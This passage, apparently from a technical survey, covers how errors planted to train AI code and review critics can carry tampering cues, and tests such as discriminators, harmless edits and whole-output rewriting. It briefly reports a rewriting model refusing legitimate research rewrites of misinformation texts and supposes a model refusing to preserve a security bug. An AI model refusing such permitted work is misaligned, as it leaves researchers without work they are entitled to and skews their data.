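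Trębacz and colleagues report a smaller gap that doesn't involve planted errors. OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the company's code-writing model Codex, found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. This could be because the reviewer misses the kinds of mistakes its own model makes, or because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty.

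Planting errors only at steps a model often gets wrong would help to separate the explanations. If these errors were recognised no more often than natural ones, the random choice of steps would be responsible for the gap in recognition. Wu and colleagues tried more elaborate ways of choosing steps, but don't report whether any of them favoured steps that were hard for the models.

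## Testing whether the data give planted errors away

Before training a critic on a set of planted errors, researchers can check the set for cues by training a tamper discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell tampered outputs from untouched ones. If a strong discriminator does no better than chance, the data probably contain few cues a critic could exploit. If it does well, something distinguishes the tampered outputs, but that could be the errors themselves.

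### CriticGPT's discriminators

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators partly to check that there was no trivial way to detect the bugs their contractors had planted. They were also following up on a question from Saunders and colleagues, who had asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw.

Each discriminator was a language model that read a program and estimated the probability that it was good. The smallest had about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the largest had as much as GPT-4. The researchers scored them by

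balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered programs flagged + share of untouched programs passed).

A discriminator that flags everything gets 50%, the same as one that guesses.

The small discriminators performed poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. McAleese and colleagues plot this rise without giving exact figures, and conclude that small models can't easily detect the bugs.

This is good evidence against crude, common cues. The spacing cue from the worked example would give a balanced accuracy of 87.5% by itself, and a small model could learn it. It is weaker evidence against rarer cues. A cue that appears in 15% of tampered programs and 1% of untouched ones would give a balanced accuracy of only 57%, but a critic could still use it to detect about one planted bug in seven.

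CriticGPT was also not a small model. The discriminator closest to it in size is the best guide to what it could have detected, and the larger discriminators were more accurate.

McAleese and colleagues also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. More generally, the discriminators' scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out everything a model knows about an answer's flaws.

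The critic caught 54% of the bugs in tampered programs that the discriminator confidently passed. If it had relied only on traces that the discriminator could see, it should have missed them, so it must have been using something else, presumably an understanding of the code.

However, a skilled critic can still get much of its score from a cue, as in the worked example. Estimating how much a cue helps would require the critics' recall on the other 90% of cases, which McAleese and colleagues don't give. Even then, a gap in recall between the two groups could arise because the bugs that fool a discriminator are harder to find.

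The two models also had different tasks. A discriminator classifies the whole program once, whereas a critic can make several comments and succeeds if any one of them describes the bug. CriticGPT with its search step highlighted four passages on average.

### Separating the trace from the bug

A discriminator can flag a tampered program because it sees a trace of the edit or because it finds the bug. A larger model is probably better at both, since it is more likely to notice a line that ChatGPT would not have written and it knows more about Python. The graph would look the same whichever ability caused the rise.

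The discriminators may have relied partly on finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained them on a large amount of additional good and bad code from various sources, and chose the mix that gave the best accuracy on the tampering task. Code from elsewhere would not usually contain these contractors' traces, so if it helped, it probably taught the discriminators about bugs. The researchers do not describe the sources or report how much the additional code improved accuracy.

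Harmless edits would separate the ability to find errors from the ability to recognize tampering. A tamperer would edit some programs in the usual way but leave them correct. For example, a contractor might replace `for price in prices:` with `for i in range(0,len(prices)):` and adjust the next line to match. The edit still shows the contractor's habits, but the loop covers every price.

Suppose three discriminators each flag 60% of tampered programs and 10% of untouched ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Harmless edits would show how they differ:

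| How the discriminator works | Tampered, flagged | Untouched, flagged | Harmless edits, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees traces only | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Finds bugs only | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Does some of each | 60% | 10% | 30% |

A rough estimate of how much of the performance comes from traces is

(harmless flagged − untouched flagged) / (tampered flagged − untouched flagged).

For the discriminator that does some of each, this is 20/50, or 40%.

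Developers could also train a new discriminator to tell harmlessly edited programs from untouched ones. Neither group contains a planted bug, so if the groups are otherwise alike, the discriminator can succeed only by using traces of editing. If they instead trained it to tell tampered programs from harmlessly edited ones, both groups would contain traces, and success would mostly reflect an ability to find bugs.

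These comparisons work only if the harmless edits resemble the harmful ones in everything except the bug. A contractor with no bug to hide might edit less carefully or choose an easier part of the program. One solution would be to have the contractor choose the program and line before learning, at random, whether to plant a bug or make a harmless change. This would also remove differences that come from selection, such as the longer questions in CriticGPT's tampered data. Running the program's tests after each edit would catch most accidental bugs.

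This control will still miss some traces, such as a comment that the planted bug has made false. A harmless edit rarely leaves such a contradiction because it does not change what the program does, so a discriminator that relied on false comments would seem to be finding bugs.

McAleese and colleagues describe no harmless edits. An easier check would have been to run the discriminators on the natural errors in their data, the Human Detected Bugs. A discriminator that recognised only traces of editing would flag these no more often than correct programs. If the flag rate fell only part of the way from its level on inserted bugs to its level on correct programs, the result would be harder to interpret, because the inserted bugs also differed from the detected ones in type and difficulty.

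### Asking judges which errors are planted

Another way to stop bug-finding from affecting the result is to compare planted errors with natural ones. Both groups then contain errors, so finding an error doesn't reveal whether it was planted. A judge can still tell the two apart by recognising a trace of the tampering, or by noticing a mistake that people don't normally make.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, did this with 1,300 bugs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted in six Java projects. The model then reworked the surrounding code while keeping each bug intact. The bugs belong to a benchmark in which coding agents must write a test that exposes a reported bug.

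The researchers sampled 700 of the planted bugs and matched them with 700 historical ones by repository and edit size. Judges saw each bug as a patch, a record of the line changes that turned working code into buggy code. For the historical bugs, the patch was often the developers' fix in reverse. The researchers standardised the formatting and hid the commit details, but left comments and helper functions visible because they might give a planted bug away.

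The judges were two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, they saw a planted and a historical patch side by side and chose the more realistic one. They judged each pair twice, swapping the patches' positions the second time. In the other, they saw a single patch and estimated three times the probability that it was planted.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
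|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two patches | 51.6% (49.1–54.2%) | 52.1% (49.6–54.6%) |
| Judging one patch | 51.7% (50.1–53.4%) | 52.1% (50.5–53.7%) |
| Choosing between two patches, with artifacts added on purpose | 92.0% (87.0–96.0%) | 84.5% (78.5–89.5%) |

The brackets hold 90% confidence intervals, except for the added artifacts, where they hold 95% intervals.

The models were not answering at random. GPT-5.6-Terra chose the same patch whichever order the two were shown in for 479 pairs (68%), picking the historical patch in 251 of them and the planted one in 228. Its judgments of which patches looked realistic were fairly stable, but they had little to do with where the patches came from.

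Accuracy near 50% could also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. To guard against this, Qi and colleagues counted accuracy between 45% and 55% as practically the same as guessing, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside this equivalence range. An interval that merely includes 50% is weak evidence of guessing, because a tiny study's interval is so wide that it nearly always includes 50%. Both models met the requirement on both tasks. On a supplementary measure of how well Claude's probabilities ranked the paired patches, the interval went slightly beyond the range.

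Equivalence means only that any difference is small. The intervals for judging one patch lie entirely above 50%, so both models probably had a slight ability to recognise planted bugs. Suppose a judge recognises the planted patch in a share c of pairs and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = 50% + c/2.

Claude's 52.1% would mean that it recognised about 4% of planted patches, and the top of its interval would mean about 9%.

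The positive controls test whether the judge models could notice a trace. For 100 pairs, Qi and colleagues added unnecessary helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to the planted patch without changing the bug. If the models had also guessed on these pairs, their results on the ordinary pairs would have been uninformative. Both models did much better than guessing and passed the required 80%.

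But the judges missed some of these artifacts, even though they were meant to be conspicuous. By the same formula, Claude recognised them in only about 69% of cases, and would presumably do worse with subtler ones. If Claude noticed one in five real traces, its 4% recognition rate on ordinary pairs would be consistent with a trace in about a fifth of the planted patches.

Matching the patches by size may also have hidden a cue. In a subset of 400 bugs that each inverted a condition, the patches averaged 65 non-empty lines after one round of reworking and 244 after ten. Inverting a condition can take a single changed line, so a patch this long might suggest that the bug was planted. The judges could not use length as a cue because they compared each patch with a historical patch of similar size.

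The historical bugs were also mistakes that developers had made in real projects. Qi and colleagues don't claim that planted and historical bugs are alike in general. A critic that reviews a language model's work needs planted errors that look like that model's own mistakes, which can differ from those of human developers.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar study with human judges. Language models planted bugs in correct Python solutions to create the benchmark. Experts with more than five years of Python experience then read 200 buggy programs with their task descriptions, half from the new benchmark and half from an existing one, DebugBench, matched by number of bugs and type of problem. The experts judged whether each bug had occurred naturally or been injected by a language model. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.1–61.7%), which is not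 significantly different from guessing.

The study is weaker than the one by Qi and colleagues. It had no positive control and no equivalence range, and 200 judgments would have been too few for a range of 45–55%. Even if the experts had scored exactly 50%, the 90% interval would have run from about 44% to 56%. The experts also saw whole programs instead of patches, which is closer to a critic's position, but they may have been guessing because they hadn't found the bug.

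A bigger problem is that the researchers treat the bugs in the comparison group, DebugBench, as natural, but call the benchmark "synthetic" in the same appendix. If both groups contain planted bugs, even experts who are good at recognising them would do little better than guess.

### What prompted judges can miss

A judge that works from instructions must rely on its own idea of what a planted bug looks like. Qi and colleagues' models judged each patch afresh, so they could not learn from earlier ones. A critic in training gets feedback on thousands of examples, and can learn that a feature is associated with planted errors even if nobody would find it suspicious.

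For instance, a contractor planting errors might always write `range(0, n)` instead of `range(n)`. Many programmers write loops that way, so neither an expert nor a prompted model would have reason to treat it as a sign of tampering. A classifier trained on a few hundred of the contractor's edits might detect it easily.

GPT-4's natural language inference examples looked sound when Proebsting and Poliak read them one at a time, but a trained classifier could predict nearly all the labels from the hypotheses alone.

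Qi and colleagues could therefore make their test stricter without collecting more bugs. They have 1,400 patches with known sources, enough to train a classifier on some projects and test it on the others. If the classifier also did no better than guessing, that would be stronger evidence that the planted bugs carry no usable traces, though it would not rule out a cue that takes more than 1,400 examples to learn.

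### Text-only baselines

Researchers can also test whether a seemingly sophisticated detector beats a method that just compares words. Partial-input baselines served a similar purpose in natural language inference. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied the idea to hallucination detection, which aims to recognise when a language model has produced a fluent but false statement. Many detectors do this by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in the hope that these indicate when the model is unsure or wrong.

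Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models. In four of the datasets, the researchers who built them supplied the answers, and the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. In the other two, a model wrote its answer freely, and someone labelled it afterwards. Errors in the supplied answers are comparable to planted errors, while errors in the freely generated answers are comparable to natural ones. ChatGPT wrote the answer pairs in HaluEval, one of the supplied datasets. In MedHallu, another supplied dataset, GPT-4 wrote the pairs after being shown the correct answer, much as a tamperer starts from a working program.

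The text-only baseline measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer by the words they contain, giving rarer words more weight. It does not use activations. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Subject | Examples | Answers | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
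| HaluEval | General questions | 500 | Supplied | 0.98 |
| Legal | Court cases | 499 | Supplied | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Medicine | 500 | Supplied | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions | 1,634 | Supplied | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth | News and questions based on source texts | 500 | Freely generated | about 0.50 |
| HaluBench | Questions from several fields | 500 | Freely generated | about 0.50 |

On the supplied answers, the methods that exploit the artifact scored 0.85 to 1.00, but they scored near chance once the researchers removed it. The text-only score explained 81% of the variance in the detectors' scores on these datasets and 8% on the freely generated ones.

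On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT, two detectors trained on labelled hallucinations, scored up to about 0.91, while methods that did not use labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, whether or not it used labels.

One of the near-chance methods was trained on planted errors, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu created by swapping names, changing numbers, flipping negations and violating boundaries in existing answers. Its failure on freely generated answers would be expected if detectors learn to recognise the corruption rather than the falsehood. But other label-free methods that weren't trained on planted errors also failed, so the result can't be attributed to the planting.

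The baseline's scores are weaker evidence of cues than they appear. The baseline needs the reference answer, which a detector would not have in ordinary use. Similarity to a correct answer also partly measures correctness, so a high score need not mean that the false answers have a recognisable style. The researchers flag a detector as possibly relying on the artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. This warning is sensible, but two methods can get similar scores for different reasons.

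The fall to 0.50 on the freely generated answers shows that this comparison of words no longer works, but the text may still contain cues. A classifier trained on the answers alone might find some, and it would be closer to what a critic could learn. The supplied and generated datasets also differ in subject and in how they were labelled, so the change in answer source may not be the only reason for the drop.

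## Testing whether a trained critic depends on the cues

A tamper discriminator can show that planted errors carry traces, but a critic trained on those errors may not rely on those traces. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the critic's input and see whether its verdicts change, or compare its results on outputs that differ in a known way.

### Harmless edits and the two-by-two design

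Outputs can differ in whether a tamperer has edited them and in whether they contain an error. This gives four groups:

| | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited | Correct output | Natural error |
| Edited by a tamperer | Harmless edit | Planted error |

An evaluation that uses only correct outputs and planted errors compares two groups that differ in both respects, so a high flag rate on planted errors could be a response to the error or to the edit. Suppose two critics flag the following shares of each group (the numbers are invented):

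| Group | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless edit | 45% | 12% |
| Planted error | 85% | 70% |
| Natural error | 40% | 68% |

Critic A does better than critic B when the test includes only correct outputs and planted errors, catching 15 percentage points more of the planted errors with the same false alarm rate. But a harmless edit raises A's flag rate from 10% to 45%, and A catches far fewer natural errors than B. If one output in twenty has a natural error, 17% of A's flags are right, compared with 26% of B's.

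Critic A has some skill, since it flags planted errors 40 points more often than harmless edits. The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the traces contribute. A harmless edit leads A to flag 39% of the correct outputs it would otherwise have passed (35 of every 90). If the same trace had the same effect on natural errors, A would flag 63% of them instead of 40%. It flags 85% of planted errors, so the other 22 points must come from something else. The planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, or harmful edits may leave traces that harmless ones don't.

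The two groups without errors give the clearest evidence that a critic relies on the cues, because researchers can show it the same output before and after the edit. Planted and natural errors are harder to compare because they may also differ in type, difficulty and task. If A had flagged only 12% of harmless edits, the gap between 85% and 40% would instead suggest that the planted errors were easy or unrepresentative.

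One way to make a matching harmless edit is to take a planted error and fix only the bug. In the room-booking program, changing `start<=other_end` to `start<other_end` corrects the contractor's line, but the line still lacks the spaces that the original model always used. The two versions differ by one character, so a critic that flags both equally often is not responding to the bug.

Researchers need a separate test for false comments, because repairing the code makes the comment true again. They could change only the comment in a correct function. A critic that then flags the comment as wrong is correct, while one that reports a bug in the code has relied on the contradiction between the comment and the code.

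Harmless edits can't expose a critic that uses a trace only to decide where to look, because it would examine the edited line, find nothing wrong and pass the program, as critic B usually does. To expose it, researchers would have to restyle a line that already contains a natural error. For example, the invented critic described earlier, which can examine only ten of a program's 60 lines, catches 15% of natural bugs but would catch 90% if the faulty lines had odd spacing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* used a similar test on judge models, moving the cue and leaving the error where it was.

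Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. With 200 different outputs in each group, the 95% margin of error on critic B's two-point rise would be about six points either way. Showing the critic both versions of each output would usually narrow the margin.

### Vulnerability detectors and meaning-preserving changes

No published study of a critic, including the one by McAleese and colleagues, appears to have used harmless edits. The closest work is on vulnerability detectors, models that predict whether a function contains a security flaw.

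*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six detectors built on language models for code, such as CodeBERT. The main data were C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. A program altered the test functions without changing what they do, for example by renaming parameters, adding white space or inserting a comment.

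Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points from 65.7%. Changing white space and names had little effect, but changing the order of a function's parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. Pasting in code from the training set as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

The average false alarm rate rose by 3.5 points, while recall rose by only 0.4 points. CodeBERT's false alarm rate rose by 14 points. The changes could not have introduced a vulnerability, so the detector must have been responding to surface features.

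Risse and Böhme also tested the detectors on vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions. Accuracy was 43.4%, worse than guessing. Half the functions in this test were vulnerable, so the detectors must have flagged the patched versions about 13 points more often than the vulnerable ones.

The published false alarm rates are 64.9% for patched functions and 13.1% for ordinary functions without a vulnerability. The second figure is probably too low, because together with the published recall it implies an accuracy of about 80% on ordinary functions, well above the 65.7% that the detectors reached. Each figure may be the best value from several rounds of training.

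Critic developers could easily run the equivalent of the patch test, because every tampered answer has an original. Comparing how often the critic flags each version controls for differences that come from selecting which answers to tamper with. For example, a critic that had learned to flag answers to long questions would flag the original almost as often as the tampered version. This comparison doesn't control for traces of the edit, so it can't replace testing on harmless edits.

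Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues trained five large language models to detect vulnerabilities. The models scored well when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but raised many false alarms on patched functions and did worse after meaning-preserving changes. Their performance also correlated weakly with how much the patch had altered the text. The correlation was below 0.1 for every model, so it explains less than 1% of the variation.

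Training the models to reason step by step reduced these problems but also lowered recall. A model that flags very little has few verdicts that an edit could change, so it can look robust without understanding more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this floor effect may partly explain why the reasoning models' results did not measurably depend on patch size.

Combined scores can hide a change in behaviour too. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a detector based on a language model, reports that meaning-preserving changes lowered precision and raised recall on one dataset. The detector may have been flagging more functions, whether or not they were vulnerable. The F1 score can stay nearly constant when this happens, so researchers should report the flag rate for each of the four groups.

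If developers trained a detector on harmless changes, the test should use a different kind of change. When Risse and Böhme applied the same kind of change in training and testing, the average loss of accuracy shrank from 2.5 points to 0.7, but when the kinds differed, the loss was 3.2 points.

None of these results demonstrates a tampering artifact. The vulnerabilities came mostly from real software projects, and automated edits such as renaming parameters don't reproduce a tamperer's habits. A critic that had learned to recognise one contractor's spacing could pass all these tests, so a test for tampering artifacts needs harmless edits made by the tamperers themselves.

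### Planted and natural errors in the same designs

Another approach is to compare planted and natural errors while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Mahmud did this with 42 circuit designs. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, and ten of the twelve missed natural bugs more often. They rejected 22.0% of the correct modules in the natural-bug test and 20.6% in the planted-bug test. Both tests used the same correct modules, so this difference is presumably noise, and the reviewers didn't catch more planted bugs just because they were readier to flag modules.

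This gap shows that the planted bugs were easier. It isn't evidence that the reviewers relied on cues, because they were off-the-shelf models that Mahmud had not trained on planted bugs, so they had no chance to learn this tampering program's traces.

How much easier planted bugs are to find than natural ones depends on the kind of bug. On the full set of 50 designs with planted bugs, the reviewers missed 6 of 120 bugs (5.0%) that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, close to the 5.6% they missed among natural bugs on the matched designs. They missed 1 of 168 bugs that replaced one operator with another. Developers could remove most of the difference in difficulty by choosing planted errors that an untrained model misses about as often as natural ones.

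Wrong labels can also produce a gap. Planted errors usually have more reliable labels because someone put the errors there, so mislabelled natural errors can make a critic seem to depend on planting. Mahmud found that six supposedly buggy modules worked correctly and failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses in the original set of 120 designs, and Mahmud removed them from the main results. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that their dataset labelled vulnerable and confirmed only 68, while 23 had no vulnerability and 9 were unclear.

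Detection rates for planted and natural errors may differ even before training, so it helps to measure the gap both before and after. Suppose an untrained model finds 50% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones, and training raises these figures to 80% and 55%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 25. Differences in difficulty and wrong labels were there before training, so they are unlikely to explain much of the increase. The critic may have learned to detect traces of tampering, or it may have specialised in the kinds of error that tamperers plant. Testing the critic on harmless edits would help separate these explanations.

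### Errors from an unfamiliar tamperer

If a critic has learned one tamperer's habits, it should do worse on errors planted by someone else. *HalluPeer* tests this with detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews. One real example of such a statement is a reviewer asking why the researchers had set a threshold at 0.5, when their paper gave it as 0.2.

To create the training data, the researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences in human-written reviews so that they contradicted the paper or went beyond it. The model followed instructions from a detailed taxonomy of errors. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-32B to detect the altered reviews, and tested it on errors planted by two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The scores are F1 for whole reviews:

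| Conference | Planted by Qwen, as in training | Planted by Mistral | Planted by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 89.8% | 87.8% | 91.7% |
| ICLR 2024 | 89.1% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

For single sentences, the shifts ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.4 points. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on more than stylistic tics.

The result is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on Qwen's phrasing, but it doesn't rule out dependence on cues that the three tamperers share. All three followed the same taxonomy, which Mistral and Llama had helped to create, and the same rules about which sentences to alter. Each replaced a sentence written by a person with one written by a model, so a detector that recognised machine-written sentences would do well on all three.

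Very different writers can leave similar traces if they follow the same instructions, as crowd workers and GPT-4 did in Proebsting and Poliak's study. A stricter test would therefore change the instructions and the editing method as well as the tamperer, for example by training the critic on contractors' bugs and testing it on bugs planted by a program.

A critic may score lower on a new tamperer's errors just because those errors are harder. Geva and colleagues checked for this by adding some of a new writer's examples to the training data and seeing whether accuracy recovered on that writer's other examples. The same check would work for tamperers.

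### From planted errors to real reviews

The researchers also tested the detector on unaltered reviews. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 and found 20 with hallucinations, meaning claims that the reviewed paper did not support. A detector trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

Counting by review, 20 of the detector's 272 flags were right, a precision of 7.4%, so an editor would have to check almost 14 flagged reviews to find each genuine case. The researchers also inspected 200 flags from a larger set of real reviews and confirmed only 11. They suggest using the detector as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt and no special training, found 17 of the 20 with three false alarms, a precision of 85%.

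The detector must have used more than traces of the planting. Real reviews have no such traces, so a detector that relied only on them would have flagged flawed and sound reviews at about the same rate. At a rate of 22%, it would have found four or five of the 20 flawed reviews.

However, Qwen3-32B could already find most of the real hallucinations before training. The approximate figures below follow from the published precision and recall:

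| Reviews flagged | Before training | After training on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviews with planted errors | 61% | 85% |
| Unaltered reviews in the same test | about 36% | about 13% |
| Real reviews with hallucinations | 95% | 100% |
| Real reviews without hallucinations | 29.5% | 22.1% |

Training reduced false alarms by almost two-thirds in the planted-error test but by only a quarter on real reviews. Traces of tampering could explain part of this difference, because a review with no machine-written sentence is very likely to be unaltered in the planted-error test. But if the detector had learned to treat the absence of a trace as strong evidence that a review was sound, it should have started to miss real hallucinations, and it didn't.

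The selection of reviews may be a better explanation. For the planted-error data, the researchers kept only reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, the summary that informs the conference's decision. These reviews may contain fewer doubtful statements than ordinary ones. Recall on real reviews also had little room to rise, and with a sample of only 20, true recall could be as low as 83%.

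*HalluPeer*'s pipeline also produced harmless edits. After Qwen rewrote a sentence, a model checked whether the meaning had changed, and the pipeline discarded the rewrite as a failed attempt if it had not. Qwen wrote these discarded sentences under the same instructions as the planted errors, but they introduced no error. Running the detector on them, after a person had confirmed that they were harmless, would have tested how much it relied on traces of tampering, with little extra work.

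### Checking the stated reason

A critic can also correctly call an output flawed but give the wrong reason. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a reviewer correctly called a module buggy. Two language models saw the specification, the correct and buggy modules, and the results of the failed simulation. They judged whether the reviewer's explanation named the real defect, claimed a defect that didn't exist, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements. A person checked the 50 explanations labelled as false claims and agreed with the label on 48.

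Overall, 1,234 of the explanations (94%) named the real defect, but reviewers varied widely:

| Reviewer | Buggy modules flagged, of 114 | Explanations that named the real defect | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 41.2% |

Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 rejected even more correct modules than Llama did, yet it usually found the real defect when there was one. So the false alarm rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can correctly explain the bugs it catches.

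In one case, the specification required everything to change on the clock signal, but the module's reset could act at any time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy because of a legal SystemVerilog construct, and neither mentioned the reset. An ordinary evaluation would have given both full credit.

An audit of explanations would expose a critic that uses a cue only to decide that something is wrong, because that critic would have to guess or invent the fault. But it would miss a critic that uses the cue to find the right line, because that critic's explanations would be true.

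A correct explanation also does not show what caused the verdict, especially if the critic gives the verdict first. In 15 of the responses that Mahmud collected, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained why it was buggy. When Mahmud asked for a step-by-step check before the verdict, all 15 verdicts were right. This prompt also cut GPT-4.1's false rejections from 58.8% to 19.3%, while asking for the reason first without a step-by-step check cut them only to 33.3%. A test for cues should therefore use the same prompt and output format for every group.

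The judges are also biased. Both models in Mahmud's audit rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to nine points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a judge from a different developer or checking a sample by hand would be safer.

Auditors could also check which lines the critic comments on after a harmless edit. If it flags the edited output, the fault it reports isn't real, but the line it points to may show what triggered the flag. A critic that commented on four random lines of a 60-line program would include the edited line about 7% of the time. A rate much higher than that, and much higher than the rate for the same line before the edit, would suggest that the critic was responding to the edit.

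## Removing the cues: rewriting whole outputs and other remedies

Once developers know that a critic relies on a cue, they can train it to rely on that cue less, as product-of-experts training does in natural language inference. They can also change the data so that the cue no longer separates flawed outputs from correct ones. The most thorough change is whole-output rewriting. After someone plants an error, a model rewrites the entire output but keeps the error, so no local edit remains.

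### How whole-output rewriting works

The procedure has four steps:

1. A tamperer plants an error in a correct output and writes the reference bug.
2. A model rewrites the whole flawed output, with instructions to keep the error.
3. The same model rewrites the correct outputs in the same way.
4. The developers check that each planted error survived and that no new error appeared in either group. They discard the outputs that fail.

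In the invented room-booking program, line 37 read `if start<=other_end and end>other_start:`, and the missing spaces exposed the contractor's edit. A rewrite might produce `if start <= booking.end and end > booking.start:`. The program would still wrongly report a clash between a meeting that starts at ten and one that ends at ten, but the line would look like the other 59.

If developers skipped the third step, the rewriter's style would become the new cue. It would be a stronger cue than the contractor's habits, because it would appear on every line rather than just one or two.

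The instructions for the two groups should also match. A rewriter that is given the reference bug may draw attention to the error, for instance by adding a comment that defends it, while one that isn't may correct the error by accident. One compromise is to tell the rewriter to preserve every program's behaviour exactly, including anything that looks wrong. The developers then have to discard more outputs at the checking stage.

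The best rewriter is probably the model whose work the critic will review, because the training outputs will then have the same style as the outputs the critic sees in use. With a different rewriter, the critic could learn what correct and flawed code look like in a style it will never see again.

Rewriting the whole output removes breaks in style. It also fixes leftover comments, names and later steps that still fit the original answer, provided the rewriter updates them to agree with the error. It can't remove a cue that is part of the error. An absurd mistake is just as absurd after rewriting, and if contractors keep planting the same bug, the rewritten data will contain it just as often. Differences in which tasks the tamperers received also remain, since the rewriter works on the same tasks.

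Rewriting may only partly remove surprisal as a cue. If the model would have written `<` by itself, `<=` is an improbable choice no matter who typed it. Rewriting makes the rest of the line ordinary, but the error may still stand out to a critic from the same model family.

None of the critic projects described so far reports training on wholly rewritten outputs, so the benefit for critics is still a prediction. To test it directly, researchers could train two critics on the same planted errors, one with the outputs rewritten and one without, and compare them on natural errors and harmless edits. For now, the evidence comes from related tasks.

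### Rewriting in misinformation detection

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested rewriting as a remedy for shortcuts in classifiers that detect fake news, rumours and false claims. To create strong cues, they first had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite texts in contrasting styles, such as simple or complex vocabulary. The training data paired one style mostly with false texts and the other with true ones, and the test data reversed the pairing.

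The five detectors that the researchers trained averaged 77–80% accuracy on ordinary data across 16 datasets, but 6–16% with the vocabulary cue. Accuracy that far below chance means they followed the style and largely ignored the content.

Requests to paraphrase or rewrite a text without any instruction about style had almost as strong an effect, lowering accuracy to 11–23%. A critic developer who rewrote only the flawed outputs would risk creating the same kind of cue.

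The remedy was another round of rewriting, which Wan and colleagues applied to all texts before both training and use. They tried a paraphrase, a summary that left out irrelevant details, and a version that replaced the suspected cue with a neutral alternative, such as neutral sentiment. These are the average accuracies of the BERT detector, which scored 78.1% on ordinary data:

| Cue in the training data | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
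|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Vocabulary | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Imitated age of the writer | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost accuracy but never all of it. Many scores were still below 50% after rewriting, so the cue probably outweighed the content in those cases.

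Paraphrasing worked well against vocabulary cues but hardly at all against sentiment cues, probably because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so an angry text usually stays angry. Similarly, a rewriter that has to keep a planted error will also keep whatever it treats as part of the error. If a contractor's bug comes with a comment excusing it, the rewriter may smooth the wording but keep the excuse.

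Combining methods helped on a dataset of tweets about vaccines. A neutral version alone brought another detector, DeBERTa, to 44.8% against the sentiment cue, and summarising the neutral version raised this to 69.2%.

In the last row of the table, rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points. Llama was bad at imitating writers of a particular age, so there was only a weak cue to remove. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have subtly changed whether some texts were true. When people judged a sample of texts after the cues had been added, their verdicts matched the original labels 91.2% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be the judges' own mistakes, but a critic's training set would be damaged if many of its planted errors had turned into correct code.

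When asked to imitate a writer's age or gender, Llama, the rewriter, also often refused to rewrite texts because they contained misinformation. These refusals mainly affect false texts. If developers drop those texts, the remaining errors are milder overall than the original set. If they use the unrewritten versions instead, the old style becomes a sign of falsehood. A cautious model could likewise refuse to preserve a security bug, causing the same problem in a critic's data.

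Rewriting whole outputs in use as well as in training is easier for news than for code. A false news story remains false in most paraphrases, but a bug may be a single character, so a system that rewrote each program before its critic saw it might repair the errors the critic was meant to find. The critic's comments would also quote lines the user had never written.

### Making the rest of the answer agree with the error

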